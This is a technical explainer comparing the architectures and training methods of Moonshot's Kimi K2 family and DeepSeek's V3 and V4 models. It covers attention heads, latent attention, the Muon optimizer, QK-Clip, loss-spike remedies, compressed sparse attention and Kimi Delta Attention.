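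A rough count gives the same 83%. For each earlier token, a head does 192 multiplications to compute the score and 128 to add the value to the average, or 320 in total. With 64 heads in 61 layers, that makes about 1.25 million multiplications per earlier token, and about 160 billion for 128,000 tokens. The rest of the model needs roughly one multiplication for each active parameter, or 33 billion. Doubling the heads would add another 160 billion to a total of 193 billion. (This counts full keys and values. If the software compares queries directly with the latent vectors, attention takes up even more of the total, and the increase would be about 94%.)

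To measure how much the extra heads helped, Moonshot then trained models with as many heads as layers, and others with twice as many, on equal numbers of tokens. Doubling the heads reduced the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, even though the comparison favored the models with more heads, which used more computation to process the same text. Moonshot decided that the gain did not justify the extra computation.

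Halving the heads also explains why K2 has fewer active parameters than V3. It halves the size of several attention matrices, which removes about five billion parameters that every token would otherwise use. The cache stays the same size because MLA stores the same 576 numbers for any number of heads.

The last row of the table concerns the chips. DeepSeek had spread V3's experts over eight machines with eight chips each, and limited each token to four machines because the links between machines are slower than those inside them. Moonshot dropped this limit. It spread K2's experts over only 16 chips, or two machines, during training, so a limit of four machines may have had no purpose.

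MLA is also part of why Moonshot needed QK-Clip. A common remedy for attention scores that grow too large is to rescale the queries and keys to a standard size. Moonshot ruled this out for K2 because a model with MLA never computes its full keys when it generates text, so there is nothing to rescale.

### The same design in K2.6

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, uses Moonshot's pages to trace how the design reached K2.6. Moonshot made K2.5 by further training K2's base model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, and published it in January 2026. It kept the architecture for K2.6 and for K2.7-Code, a programming model built on K2.6 and released in June.

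The configuration file that Moonshot released with K2.6 confirms the connection with DeepSeek. This file gives the model's dimensions and specifies which code to run. A copy is available in a duplicate of Moonshot's K2.6 repository on Hugging Face. The outer part of the model, which handles images, uses Moonshot's own class, KimiK25ForConditionalGeneration, but the language model inside it uses DeepseekV3ForCausalLM. SemiAnalysis also found DeepseekV3ForCausalLM in the configuration of K2.7-Code.

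This class name makes the software run K2.6's parameters through DeepSeek's code for V3, and the model would produce nonsense if its design were different from V3's. The code for reading the configuration begins with a comment that it is a copy of DeepSeek's file.

The clearest acknowledgement of DeepSeek in the K2.6 release is in a licence file on Hugging Face, *THIRD PARTY NOTICES*, where Moonshot describes the architecture as "DeepSeek-V3-like" and says it copied some of DeepSeek's code. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires the copyright notice, so Moonshot had a legal reason to mention DeepSeek there, but it didn't have to describe the architecture.

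The configuration file gives the same numbers of experts and attention heads as the K2 report, and the same MLA dimensions as V3. It also uses V3's setting for choosing experts, "noaux_tc", which refers to balancing without an auxiliary loss.

K2.6 and V3 differ in some smaller settings. The released K2.6 lacks V3's extra module for predicting one more token ahead, which DeepSeek added to improve training and which can also speed up text generation. In DeepSeek's test on a large model, the module raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%. A third-party version of K2.5 on Hugging Face adds such a module and keeps the dimensions of the attention and the experts the same.

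K2.6 also accepts texts twice as long as V3 does. Both labs extended the context window with YaRN, a published method that adjusts the rotations so that a model can handle positions beyond those in its original training. DeepSeek applied it only to the position key, the only part of an MLA key that carries a position. K2.6's settings multiply an original length of 4,096 tokens by 64, giving a window of 262,144.

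Other developers now treat the three models as one design. In July 2026, Hugging Face added a single model class for all of them to its widely used Transformers software, according to its *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* (2026).

### What DeepSeek kept and dropped in V4

K2.6 uses MLA, an attention design that DeepSeek invented but dropped in V4. DeepSeek must have made the change before Moonshot released K2.6, because it had to train V4 before releasing it.

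MLA shrinks each token's entry in the cache but still stores one entry per token. At 70 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would take up about 70 gigabytes. V4's two kinds of attention layer, Compressed Sparse Attention and Heavily Compressed Attention, store one entry for several tokens. Moonshot's users had less need of this, since K2.6 handles at most about 250,000 tokens. Moonshot changed its approach with Kimi K3 in July. SemiAnalysis lists components in K3 that none of the K2 models have.

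DeepSeek kept its expert design longer than latent attention, using it in V4 with "only minor adjustments from DeepSeek-V3". The router uses a different formula for its scores, which can now rise above 1. DeepSeek also removed the ordinary feed-forward networks in the first layers and the limit on how many machines a token can go to. Moonshot had dropped the same limit and two of the three ordinary networks in K2 nine months earlier, but DeepSeek doesn't mention K2 in connection with either change.

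V4-Pro has 384 routed experts per layer, the same number as K2. DeepSeek does not credit K2 for this number and could easily have chosen it independently, since 384 experts divide evenly among 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 chips. V4-Pro selects six experts per token instead of K2's eight, which raises the sparsity from 48 to 64. Moonshot's experiments had supported higher sparsity, and DeepSeek's researchers had seen the K2 report, which they cite. But V4-Pro has 128 attention heads per layer, as V3 did, so DeepSeek did not follow Moonshot in halving them.

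## The Muon optimizer, which DeepSeek took up after Moonshot scaled it

Muon passed from Moonshot to DeepSeek, although neither lab invented it. Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced the optimizer in *Muon* (2024) and used it to train small models. In February 2025, Moonshot worked out how to use it on larger models, and by July it had trained Kimi K2 with it. DeepSeek then adopted Moonshot's version for V4, with a few changes.

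### AdamW, the standard optimizer

In each training step, the software measures the model's prediction error on a batch of text and computes the gradient. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter increased. An optimizer uses these rates to update the parameters. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. This works poorly for language models because gradients are much larger for some parameters than for others.

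AdamW corrects for this by keeping two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square. Leaving out some small corrections, it changes a parameter w like this:

w ← w − η × (m / √v + λw)

Here η is the learning rate, and λw is the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If one parameter's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 10, m / √v is 1 for both, so apart from weight decay both parameters move by η. Real gradients fluctuate, and their positive and negative values partly cancel in m but not in v, so m / √v is usually well below 1.

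### How Muon works

Most of a model's parameters are entries in matrices. AdamW adjusts each entry separately, while Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. Multiplying a vector by a matrix changes the vector's length by a factor that depends on its direction. The matrix's singular values are these factors for a particular set of perpendicular directions.

The gradient of a weight matrix tends to have a few large singular values and many small ones, so an ordinary update changes the matrix mainly along a few directions. Muon makes the change about equally large along all of them. In its basic form, it does three things in each training step:

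1. It adds the new gradient G to a fading total of earlier gradients: M ← 0.95M + G.
2. It computes O, a matrix with the same directions as M but with all its singular values close to 1.
3. It subtracts a multiple of O from the weights: W ← W − ηO.

If M has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, subtracting a multiple of M would change the weights 100 times as much along the first direction as along the last. Muon subtracts a multiple of O instead, which changes them equally along all three. But some of the small singular values may be mostly noise, which Muon then amplifies.

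Replacing M with O is called orthogonalisation. Computing the singular values directly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, an operation that AI chips do very fast. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is above 1. It then repeats the following calculation, usually five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

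This leaves the directions of X unchanged and turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. Muon's original coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A very small singular value grows about 3.4 times in each iteration, because its cube and fifth power are negligible. But a singular value of 1 does not stay at 1:

3.4445 − 4.7750 + 2.0315 = 0.701

Jordan (2024) explains in a comment on the code that the coefficients make small singular values grow as fast as possible. This keeps the number of iterations low, but it also means the singular values never settle at exactly 1.

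Muon uses only the gradient, as AdamW does, so it is not a second-order optimizer in the usual sense, though some press accounts call it one. Second-order methods use second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The confusion may arise because the exact orthogonalisation can also be written as (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M, which multiplies the gradient total M by a matrix. Second-order methods also multiply the gradient by a matrix, but they base that matrix on second derivatives or estimates of them.

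Muon's first successes were in contests to train models quickly. Jordan and colleagues used it to cut the record time for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. They also used it to match the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. K2 is thousands of times larger than that model, and it was not clear that Muon would work at that size.

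### Moonshot's two fixes

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as they trained larger models on more text. The weights and layer outputs kept growing until they were too large for bf16 to represent precisely. This two-byte number format keeps only two or three significant digits, and above 256 it can't represent every whole number.

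The original Muon had no weight decay, which limits how large a model's weights grow, so Moonshot added the weight decay used in AdamW. It then tested the change by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Plain Muon learned faster at first than Muon with weight decay, but some of its weights grew too large. By the end of training, Muon with weight decay had a lower prediction error than both plain Muon and AdamW.

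The other problem was the size of the updates, which depends on the shape of the matrix. Suppose that O has A rows and B columns. It has as many singular values as the smaller of these two numbers, and all are about 1. The squares of a matrix's entries always add up to the sum of its squared singular values, which here is min(A, B). Dividing by the number of entries and taking the square root gives the typical size of one entry:

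√(min(A, B) / (A × B)) = 1 / √max(A, B)

The matrices in K2's experts measure 7,168 by 2,048, so a typical entry of O would be 1/√7,168, or about 0.012. For the 128-by-512 matrix that computes one head's keys, it would be 0.044, almost four times as large. Large matrices would change too slowly, and small ones so fast that training could become unstable.

Moonshot cancels this effect by multiplying O by √max(A, B). It then multiplies by 0.2, because it had found that AdamW's updates, before multiplication by the learning rate, are typically between 0.2 and 0.4:

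W ← W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

With this change, Muon can use the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. This is useful because tuning takes a lot of compute, and because AdamW still has to train the parameters that don't suit Muon. Moonshot tested the change on a model with 800 million parameters whose feed-forward matrices were four times as long as they were wide. Adjusting the update to the shape of each matrix gave a prediction error of 2.789, against 2.812 when the updates to all matrices were scaled by the same factor. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, now includes Moonshot's adjustment as an option.

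### Whether Muon is twice as efficient

Moonshot's main claim is that Muon needs only about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same prediction error. To test this, it trained models of five sizes, from 399 million parameters on 8.9 billion tokens to 1.5 billion parameters on 38.9 billion tokens. It searched for the best settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, so any advantage from tuning went to AdamW. It then fitted a curve to each optimizer's results, where C is the amount of computation:

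| Optimizer | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.608 × C^(−0.054) |
| Muon | 2.506 × C^(−0.052) |

Muon starts from a lower error, but AdamW's error falls slightly faster as computation increases. If the curves held at all sizes, Muon's lead would slowly shrink. With only five model sizes, the difference between 0.054 and 0.052 is too small to establish this, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the full factor of two in a model several hundred times larger.

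Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how much computation Muon saves. *Muon* (2025), a paper about training models with latent attention and experts, reports that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation, and that the saving grew slightly with model size. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each optimizer separately and found a smaller gain. Optimizers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models of 1.2 billion. It is unknown how much computation Muon saved either lab, because neither K2's report nor V4's compares the two optimizers at full size, which would mean training a huge model twice.

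These figures leave out Muon's effects on memory use, communication between chips and the time each training step takes. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running total per parameter instead of two averages. But AdamW can update any part of a matrix separately, while Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration needs the whole matrix, which large training runs divide among many chips. Moonshot gathers the pieces before each update, which increases communication between chips by at most a quarter. It says that the optimizer usually takes 1% to 3% as long as the rest of a training step. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about a faster version of the iteration, warns that the computation needed for an update rises quickly with the size of the model.

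Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight's architecture is a small version of DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot had therefore tested Muon on two designs close to DeepSeek's, Moonlight and then K2, before DeepSeek released a model trained with it.

### QK-Clip

Moonshot ran into another problem on the way to K2, when it trained a 53-billion-parameter model with Muon. The largest attention scores quickly rose above 1,000. Attention converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token that scores 10 points more than another receives about 22,000 times the weight. With scores in the hundreds, a head may attend to only one token. According to *Kimi K2*, scores above 1,000 usually make training unstable, with sudden jumps in the error (loss spikes) and occasionally a complete breakdown.

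Moonshot saw attention scores grow too large more often with Muon than with AdamW. It hypothesizes that Muon's updates, which are equally strong in all directions, are more likely to line up with directions in which a weight matrix is already large, and make it larger still. Attention scores depend on the product of the query weights and the key weights, so growth in one multiplies growth in the other.

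Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, acts on the weights after each update. It uses the largest score that each head produced on the current batch, which the software has already computed. If this score, S, is at most 100, QK-Clip does nothing. If it is higher, QK-Clip computes γ = 100 / S and shrinks that head's weights. In latent attention, a head's score has a content part and a position part:

score = (q · k + p · r) / √192

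Suppose S is 400, so γ is 0.25. QK-Clip multiplies the weights that produce q and k by √0.25, or 0.5, which reduces q · k to a quarter of its value. All heads share the position key r, so changing it would affect heads whose scores are normal. QK-Clip therefore leaves r unchanged and multiplies the weights that produce p by the full 0.25. Both parts of the score fall to a quarter, so the same text would now give a score of 100.

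Moonshot rejected capping the attention scores directly, which would be simpler, because the queries and keys behind them could still grow without limit. It uses the name MuonClip for the combination of Muon, Moonshot's two earlier fixes and QK-Clip.

In the first 70,000 steps of K2's training, QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the attention heads, or about 500 out of 3,904. After that, every head's largest score fell below 100, so QK-Clip no longer acted. K2 completed its 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training without a loss spike.

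Moonshot also tested whether QK-Clip made the model worse. It trained two models of 3 billion parameters, one of them with a much stricter limit of 30, and found almost no difference in prediction error. Moonshot did not train a second K2 without QK-Clip, so the smooth training run does not prove that K2 would have failed without it. But the scores above 1,000 in the smaller model show that the danger was real, and QK-Clip did keep K2's scores down.

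### DeepSeek's version of Muon

DeepSeek says it used Muon in V4 for faster learning and more stable training, but it gives no measurements of either. The table shows how its version updates a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns.

| Step | Calculation | Change from Moonshot's method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient | G | None |
| Add it to the running total | M ← 0.95M + G | None |
| Orthogonalise | O ← Newton–Schulz(0.95M + G) | Ten iterations instead of five, with different coefficients for the last two |
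| Rescale | O ← O × √max(n, m) × 0.18 | 0.18 instead of 0.2 |
| Update the weights | W ← (1 − 0.1η)W − ηO | None |

In the third row, DeepSeek adds the newest gradient a second time to give it more influence. Moonshot and Jordan also used this method, known as the Nesterov trick.

The weight decay in the last row adds up over a training run. At V4-Pro's peak learning rate of 0.0002, each step removed only 0.002% of a weight, but at that rate a weight that received no other updates would halve in about 35,000 steps. V4-Pro trained for roughly ten times that many steps, since its 33 trillion tokens came in batches of at most 94.4 million.

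DeepSeek does not explain why it chose 0.18. *MeqMuon* (2026), a paper on another variant of Muon, describes 0.2 and 0.18 as two settings for the target size of the update. Moonshot's five iterations leave many singular values below 1, so its actual updates may be slightly smaller than 0.2 and therefore closer in size to DeepSeek's.

AdamW still trains several parts of V4:

- the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors
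- the prediction head, which converts the final vectors into probabilities for the next token
- the weights of the normalisation layers
- some biases and scaling factors in the residual connections

Moonshot also kept AdamW for the first three. The normalisation weights are lists of numbers rather than matrices, so they have no singular values to equalise.

The change to the iterations is DeepSeek's main addition. It uses Muon's original coefficients eight times and then switches to a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 for the last two iterations. With these, a singular value of 1 stays at 1, because 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1. A value of 0.8 ends up very close to 1 after just one iteration:

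2 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 1.6 − 0.768 + 0.164 = 0.996

The next table follows four singular values through the calculation.

| Starting value | After 5 iterations (Moonshot's result) | After 8 iterations | After 10 iterations (DeepSeek's result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.696 | 1.081 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 1.131 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.699 | 1.086 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.471 | 0.918 | 1.000 |

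The original coefficients bring all four values close to 1 but leave them moving up and down around it, and the last two iterations settle them. The coefficients used in those two iterations would be a poor choice for the whole calculation because they only double a small value each time. Starting from 0.001, it would take about ten iterations to get close to 1.

DeepSeek publishes no comparison, so it is uncertain whether the extra precision makes V4 a better model. Moonshot had also tried ten iterations, and found that they orthogonalised the matrix more accurately but didn't improve the model. However, it reports using only the original coefficients, with which the singular values never settle at 1, so its experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from DeepSeek's version.

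The labs also differ in how they provide the whole matrices that Newton–Schulz iteration needs. Moonshot divides matrices among the chips and gathers the pieces for each update. DeepSeek assigns complete matrices to chips and balances the load between them. Outside the experts, each chip handles at most five matrices, and uneven loads usually waste less than 10% of the memory involved. DeepSeek also rounds the experts' gradients to two bytes per number before sending them between chips, which halves the data sent.

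### Why V4 does not need QK-Clip

DeepSeek limits attention scores by normalising the queries and the stored entries just before comparing them. This rescales each vector so that its numbers have a typical size of 1. V4's queries and entries have 512 numbers each, so their normalised length is √512, or about 22.6. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which is 512 here. After the usual division by √512, the maximum score is about 22.6, far below Moonshot's limit of 100.

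Training can raise this ceiling, because normalisation includes learned scaling factors. These factors seem to stay small in practice. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek reports that the largest such factor for the stored entries in its newer model is about 1.

Moonshot could not do the same in K2, which uses DeepSeek's latent attention and so has no full keys to normalise. In V4, DeepSeek replaced latent attention with a design that compares queries directly with the entries in its cache. These entries are complete vectors that can be normalised, so DeepSeek could drop QK-Clip.

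A later experiment supports the idea that the two methods can do the same job. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes small GPT-2 models whose attention collapsed because of errors from low-precision arithmetic. Normalising the queries and keys once a warning measure reached 100 prevented the collapse in three runs, and clipping at the same threshold did so in two. These models were tiny compared with V4 or K2, and their attention problems had a different cause.

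DeepSeek cites the wrong Moonshot paper for QK-Clip. It cites the paper on Muon, which appeared five months before the K2 report, where Moonshot presents QK-Clip as new.

### Loss spikes in V4

V4 had loss spikes even though its attention scores were under control. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers and found that the routers seemed to make these values worse.

DeepSeek describes a vicious cycle involving the routers but does not explain how it works. An extreme value might change the routers' scores and send tokens to different experts, which would then receive unusual updates and produce more extreme values. Normally, the same parameters determine both which experts a token uses and what those experts compute, so a bad update affects both at once.

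Anticipatory routing separates the two by using slightly older parameters to choose the experts. Some steps before the model trains on a batch, the software runs the batch through the model once and saves the routers' choices. Later, the experts process the batch with their current parameters, but the tokens go to the experts chosen earlier, so a bad update in the meantime can't change where they go.

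The extra pass through the model adds about 20% to training time while anticipatory routing is on, so DeepSeek uses the method only when the software detects a spike. The software then returns to a slightly earlier state, trains with anticipatory routing for a period and goes back to normal training. According to DeepSeek, the total added time was negligible and the method did not harm the model.

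DeepSeek used the other remedy, SwiGLU clamping, throughout the training of both V4 models. If the two quantities that an expert multiplies were −60 and 50, clamping would change them to −10 and 10, and their product from about −3,000 to about −100. The gate, which is the 50 in this example, needs no lower limit because SwiGLU converts strongly negative gate values to almost zero before multiplying.

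DeepSeek doesn't fully understand why either remedy works, and doesn't say whether Muon contributed to the extreme values. Moonshot trained K2 with Muon and similar experts and saw no spikes, which suggests that Muon alone was not the cause. But the two runs are hard to compare, because V4-Pro is about 50% larger, was trained on twice as much text, and has new attention mechanisms and residual connections. The "greater training stability" that DeepSeek attributes to Muon was not enough to keep V4 stable.

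### Changes for V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek used Muon again for V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and reduced AdamW's role further. AdamW would have needed two running averages for each of the 196 billion parameters in Engram, the new model's memory module. For Engram's tables, the embeddings, and the prediction head, DeepSeek instead uses a method that keeps only one running total.

This method follows the same steps as Muon but replaces orthogonalisation with Sinkhorn balancing. It divides each row of the update by its length, then does the same for each column, and repeats this several times until the rows and columns all have about the same typical size. It skips rows that are almost zero. Each row of an embedding table belongs to one token, so balancing the rows gives rare and common tokens similar updates. DeepSeek reports that this worked better than Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.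 DeepSeek again scales the updates by 0.18, which it notes is close to Moonshot's 0.2.

DeepSeek also changed how Muon treats attention. Ordinary Muon orthogonalises the update to the query weights of all heads together, as one matrix. This equalises the singular values of the whole matrix but not those of each head's part. If two heads have gradients with the same pattern but one head's are ten times as large, its update is still ten times as large as the other's after orthogonalisation.

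Head-wise Muon splits the matrix by head and orthogonalises each part separately, so the heads receive updates of the same size. Moonshot warned in its February 2025 paper that treating heads as separate matrices makes the updates too large, but its correction for the shape of each matrix solves that problem. DeepSeek uses the head-wise version for both query and key weights.

DeepSeek says head-wise Muon performed better than ordinary Muon, but gives no figures. It adds that the advantage had been confirmed in GLM 5, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

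## Long context and residual connections, where the labs took separate routes

DeepSeek made two large changes to V4's architecture without crediting Moonshot for either. It replaced latent attention with a design that stores and reads much less of a long text, and it widened the residual connections that carry information from layer to layer. Moonshot published different solutions to the same two problems in October 2025 and March 2026. It left them out of K2.6, which kept K2's architecture, and brought them to its main models with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

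### Why long texts are expensive

Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total work grows with the square of the length. Each attention head makes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million.

The rest of the model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however long the text is. By the earlier count for K2, which has the same design as K2.6, attention uses as much computation as the rest of the model at around 26,000 tokens, and ten times as much when K2.6's window of 262,144 tokens is full.

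The cache also grows with the text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three ways to shrink it: making each entry smaller, as latent attention (MLA) does; storing one entry for several tokens; and building some layers without a full cache of their own. V4 relies mainly on storing fewer entries, and K3 on having fewer layers with a growing cache.

### DeepSeek's compressed attention

V4 has two kinds of attention layer, and both merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges the entries of every four tokens into one and reads only the most relevant merged entries. Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges the entries of every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries. According to Hugging Face's explainer on the model, the first two layers of V4-Pro use HCA and the other 59 alternate between CSA and HCA.

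A CSA layer works in four steps:

1. For each token, it computes two candidate entries, a and b. Each is a vector of 512 numbers, and each number comes with a score.
2. After every fourth token, it merges eight candidates into one entry: the a's of the latest four tokens and the b's of the four tokens before them.
3. For each new token, a small component called the lightning indexer rates how relevant every merged entry is.
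4. The layer runs attention on the 1,024 entries with the highest ratings and on separate, unmerged entries for the last 128 tokens.

The second step merges the tokens by taking a weighted average. The layer turns the scores into weights with the same exponential formula that attention uses. It does this separately for each of the 512 positions in the vector, so it can keep different features from different tokens. If one token has a score of 2 at some position and the other seven have 0, that token supplies 51% of the merged number and the others supply 7% each. Every token also contributes to two neighbouring entries, which softens the boundaries between groups.

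The indexer has its own small queries, q₁, q₂ and so on, and one small key k for each merged entry:

rating = w₁ × max(0, q₁ · k) + w₂ × max(0, q₂ · k) + …

The w's are weights that the layer computes from the new token. The indexer uses four-bit numbers, so each rating takes little computation, but it still has to rate every merged entry in the text. DeepSeek introduced this kind of indexer with V3.2, in a method called DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), where it rated individual tokens.

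HCA merges entries the same way but without overlap, and it needs no indexer because so few entries remain. HCA layers cover the whole text coarsely, while CSA layers attend to a small part of it in more detail. The 1,024 entries a CSA layer selects represent about 4,000 tokens, or 0.4% of a million-token text.

Both kinds of layer need the window of recent tokens because a token can only attend to groups that were complete before it. Without the window, a token near the end of a group of 128 could not attend to the hundred or so tokens just before it, which are usually the most relevant.

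The table gives the numbers for one layer after a million tokens.

| | CSA | HCA | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per entry | 4 | 128 | 1 |
| Entries for the whole text | 250,000 | about 7,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Entries read for each new token | 1,024 | about 7,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Additional recent tokens | 128 | 128 | none |
| Layers in V4-Pro | 30 | 31 | none |

V4-Pro therefore stores about 7.7 million merged entries across its 61 layers, where V3.2 stored 61 million entries for the same text. Each V4 entry uses one byte for each of 448 numbers and two bytes for each of the 64 that encode position, or 576 bytes in all. The entries together take about 4.5 gigabytes. Adding the indexer's keys brings the total close to the 5 gigabytes implied by DeepSeek's comparison with a common design.

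DeepSeek puts V4-Pro's cache at 10% of V3.2's, and its computation per new token at 27%. For V4-Flash, the figures are 7% and 10%. V3.2 was already efficient because its layers also ran attention only on selected tokens, but its indexer rated a million tokens in each of 61 layers. V4-Pro's indexer rates a quarter as many entries in half as many layers. The computation figures are DeepSeek's estimates, not measured speeds. They give low-precision operations less weight than others, so part of the saving comes from the number formats.

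The new design uses each entry as both key and value for all 128 heads. V4 rotates 64 of the numbers in each entry according to the token's place in the text, and these position numbers also end up in the output of attention. DeepSeek corrects for this by rotating the output back by the current token's position, so that only the distance between that token and the one it attends to matters.

The outputs are also very large, since 128 heads with 512 numbers each make 65,536 numbers per token. A single matrix that converted these to the model's usual 7,168 would need 470 million parameters per layer, or nearly 29 billion across 61 layers, more than half of V4-Pro's active parameters. DeepSeek instead divides the heads into groups and shrinks each group's output before combining them.

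Compression must lose some information, and V4 becomes less reliable in very long texts. On MRCR, a test in which the model must find one of eight similar passages in a long conversation, V4-Pro's accuracy stays above 0.82 up to 256K tokens but drops to 0.59 at a million. DeepSeek did not train a version of V4 with full attention, so it is unclear how much of this drop comes from compression. A model with full attention might also be less accurate at a million tokens than at 256K.

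### Two sparse attention papers from February 2025

The labs had worked on this problem at the same time once before. In February 2025, DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and Moonshot published Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA). In both methods, the earlier text is divided into blocks, and each token attends in detail to only a few of them.

MoBA averages the keys in each block, compares the new token's query with these averages, and runs ordinary attention on the tokens in the best-matching blocks. This adds no parameters, so developers can switch a model between MoBA and full attention. NSA runs attention in parallel on a learned summary of every block, on the original tokens of the best blocks, and on a window of recent tokens, then combines the three results with learned weights. MoBA uses its averages only to choose blocks, while NSA's summaries also contribute to the output,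 which gives the model a rough view of the whole text.

Neither NSA nor MoBA makes the cache smaller, because any block might be chosen later and its original tokens must stay available. V4's CSA runs attention on the merged entries themselves, so it can discard the original ones once they leave the window. It still keeps NSA's overall plan, so V4 has more in common with NSA than with MoBA.

### Moonshot's linear attention

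Moonshot then turned to layers whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the context. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, in which about three quarters of the attention layers use a new method called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA).

KDA is a form of linear attention. Standard attention has to keep every key because it applies an exponential function to each comparison of a key with the query. Linear attention leaves out the exponential, so the output for a query q can be rearranged:

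v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

Here the k's and v's are the keys and values of the earlier tokens, and each vkᵀ is a matrix. The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can build it up token by token and then discard the keys and values. This sum, called the state S, stays the same size however long the text is.

In this simple form, the layer only adds to the state, and after many tokens the stored values interfere with each other. SemiAnalysis (2026) traces KDA through a series of methods that improved on this. The table shows how each method updates the state when a new token arrives, with formulas from *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison of such methods.

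| Method | Forgetting | Adding the new token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | S ← S + vkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | None | S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | S ← αS | S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S ← SD | S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ |

In the last three rows, Sk is the value that the state currently returns for the key k. The layer corrects a fraction β of the difference between Sk and the new value v, where β depends on the token. Gated DeltaNet first multiplies the whole state by a number α between 0 and 1, so old information fades. KDA instead uses a diagonal matrix D, which has a separate number for each feature of the key and can therefore preserve some features while others fade.

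Suppose each key has two features, each value is a single number, and the state is (6, 4). A token arrives with key (1, 0), value 10, and β = 0.5. If D keeps all of the first feature and half of the second, the state becomes (6, 2). Reading the state with this key gives 6, which is 4 too low. The layer corrects half of that error, so the new state is (8, 2). Gated DeltaNet could not have halved the second number without also halving the first.

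Researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed Gated DeltaNet. Its first author, Songlin Yang, also co-wrote Kimi Linear, so Moonshot's approach builds on work from outside both labs.

A state of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text. *Kimi Linear* tests this limit with tasks such as repeating a random sequence of tokens backwards. In tiny models, KDA did better than Gated DeltaNet and another linear method, Mamba2, which failed every task. Moonshot still considered retrieval from long texts the main weakness of purely linear models, so it kept one layer of MLA for every three of KDA.

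Moonshot chose this ratio by training 16-layer models with equal amounts of computation and comparing their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Perplexity was 5.65 with three KDA layers per MLA layer, 5.66 with one, 5.70 with seven, and 5.82 with fifteen. A model with only MLA scored 5.77, so replacing three quarters of the full attention layers lowered perplexity as well as making the model more efficient.

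The MLA layers in Kimi Linear have no position encoding, because KDA's gradual forgetting already indicates which tokens are recent. They don't need the rotated position key that complicated DeepSeek's original MLA. Moonshot could also extend Kimi Linear's context without the adjustment to rotations that K2.6 needed.

To test the design at a larger scale, Moonshot trained the 48-billion-parameter model and two comparison models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One comparison model used MLA in every layer, and the other used Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA. *Kimi Linear* gives these scores:

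| Test | Kimi Linear | Gated DeltaNet with MLA | MLA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, 4K tokens) | 51.0 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
| RULER (finding and combining information, 128K tokens) | 84.3 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

Only about a quarter of the layers have a growing cache, so the cache shrinks by up to 75%. The code page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* reports that the model was about four times as fast as the MLA model at 128K tokens, and produced each token 6.3 times as fast at a million. Part of the second gain comes from using the freed memory to process more texts at once, so a single user would not see all of it.

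These results are good evidence for KDA at this size, since the three models differed only in their attention. But the model is about a twentieth as large as K2.6, and Moonshot had not yet shown that the design would work in a trillion-parameter model.

### Whether V4 continues Kimi's long-context research

DeepSeek built V4's attention on its own sparse attention from V3.2 and credits several outside groups for smaller parts. Its technical report cites no Moonshot work on attention and does not support the claim, made in some press accounts, that V4 continues Kimi's research on long contexts.

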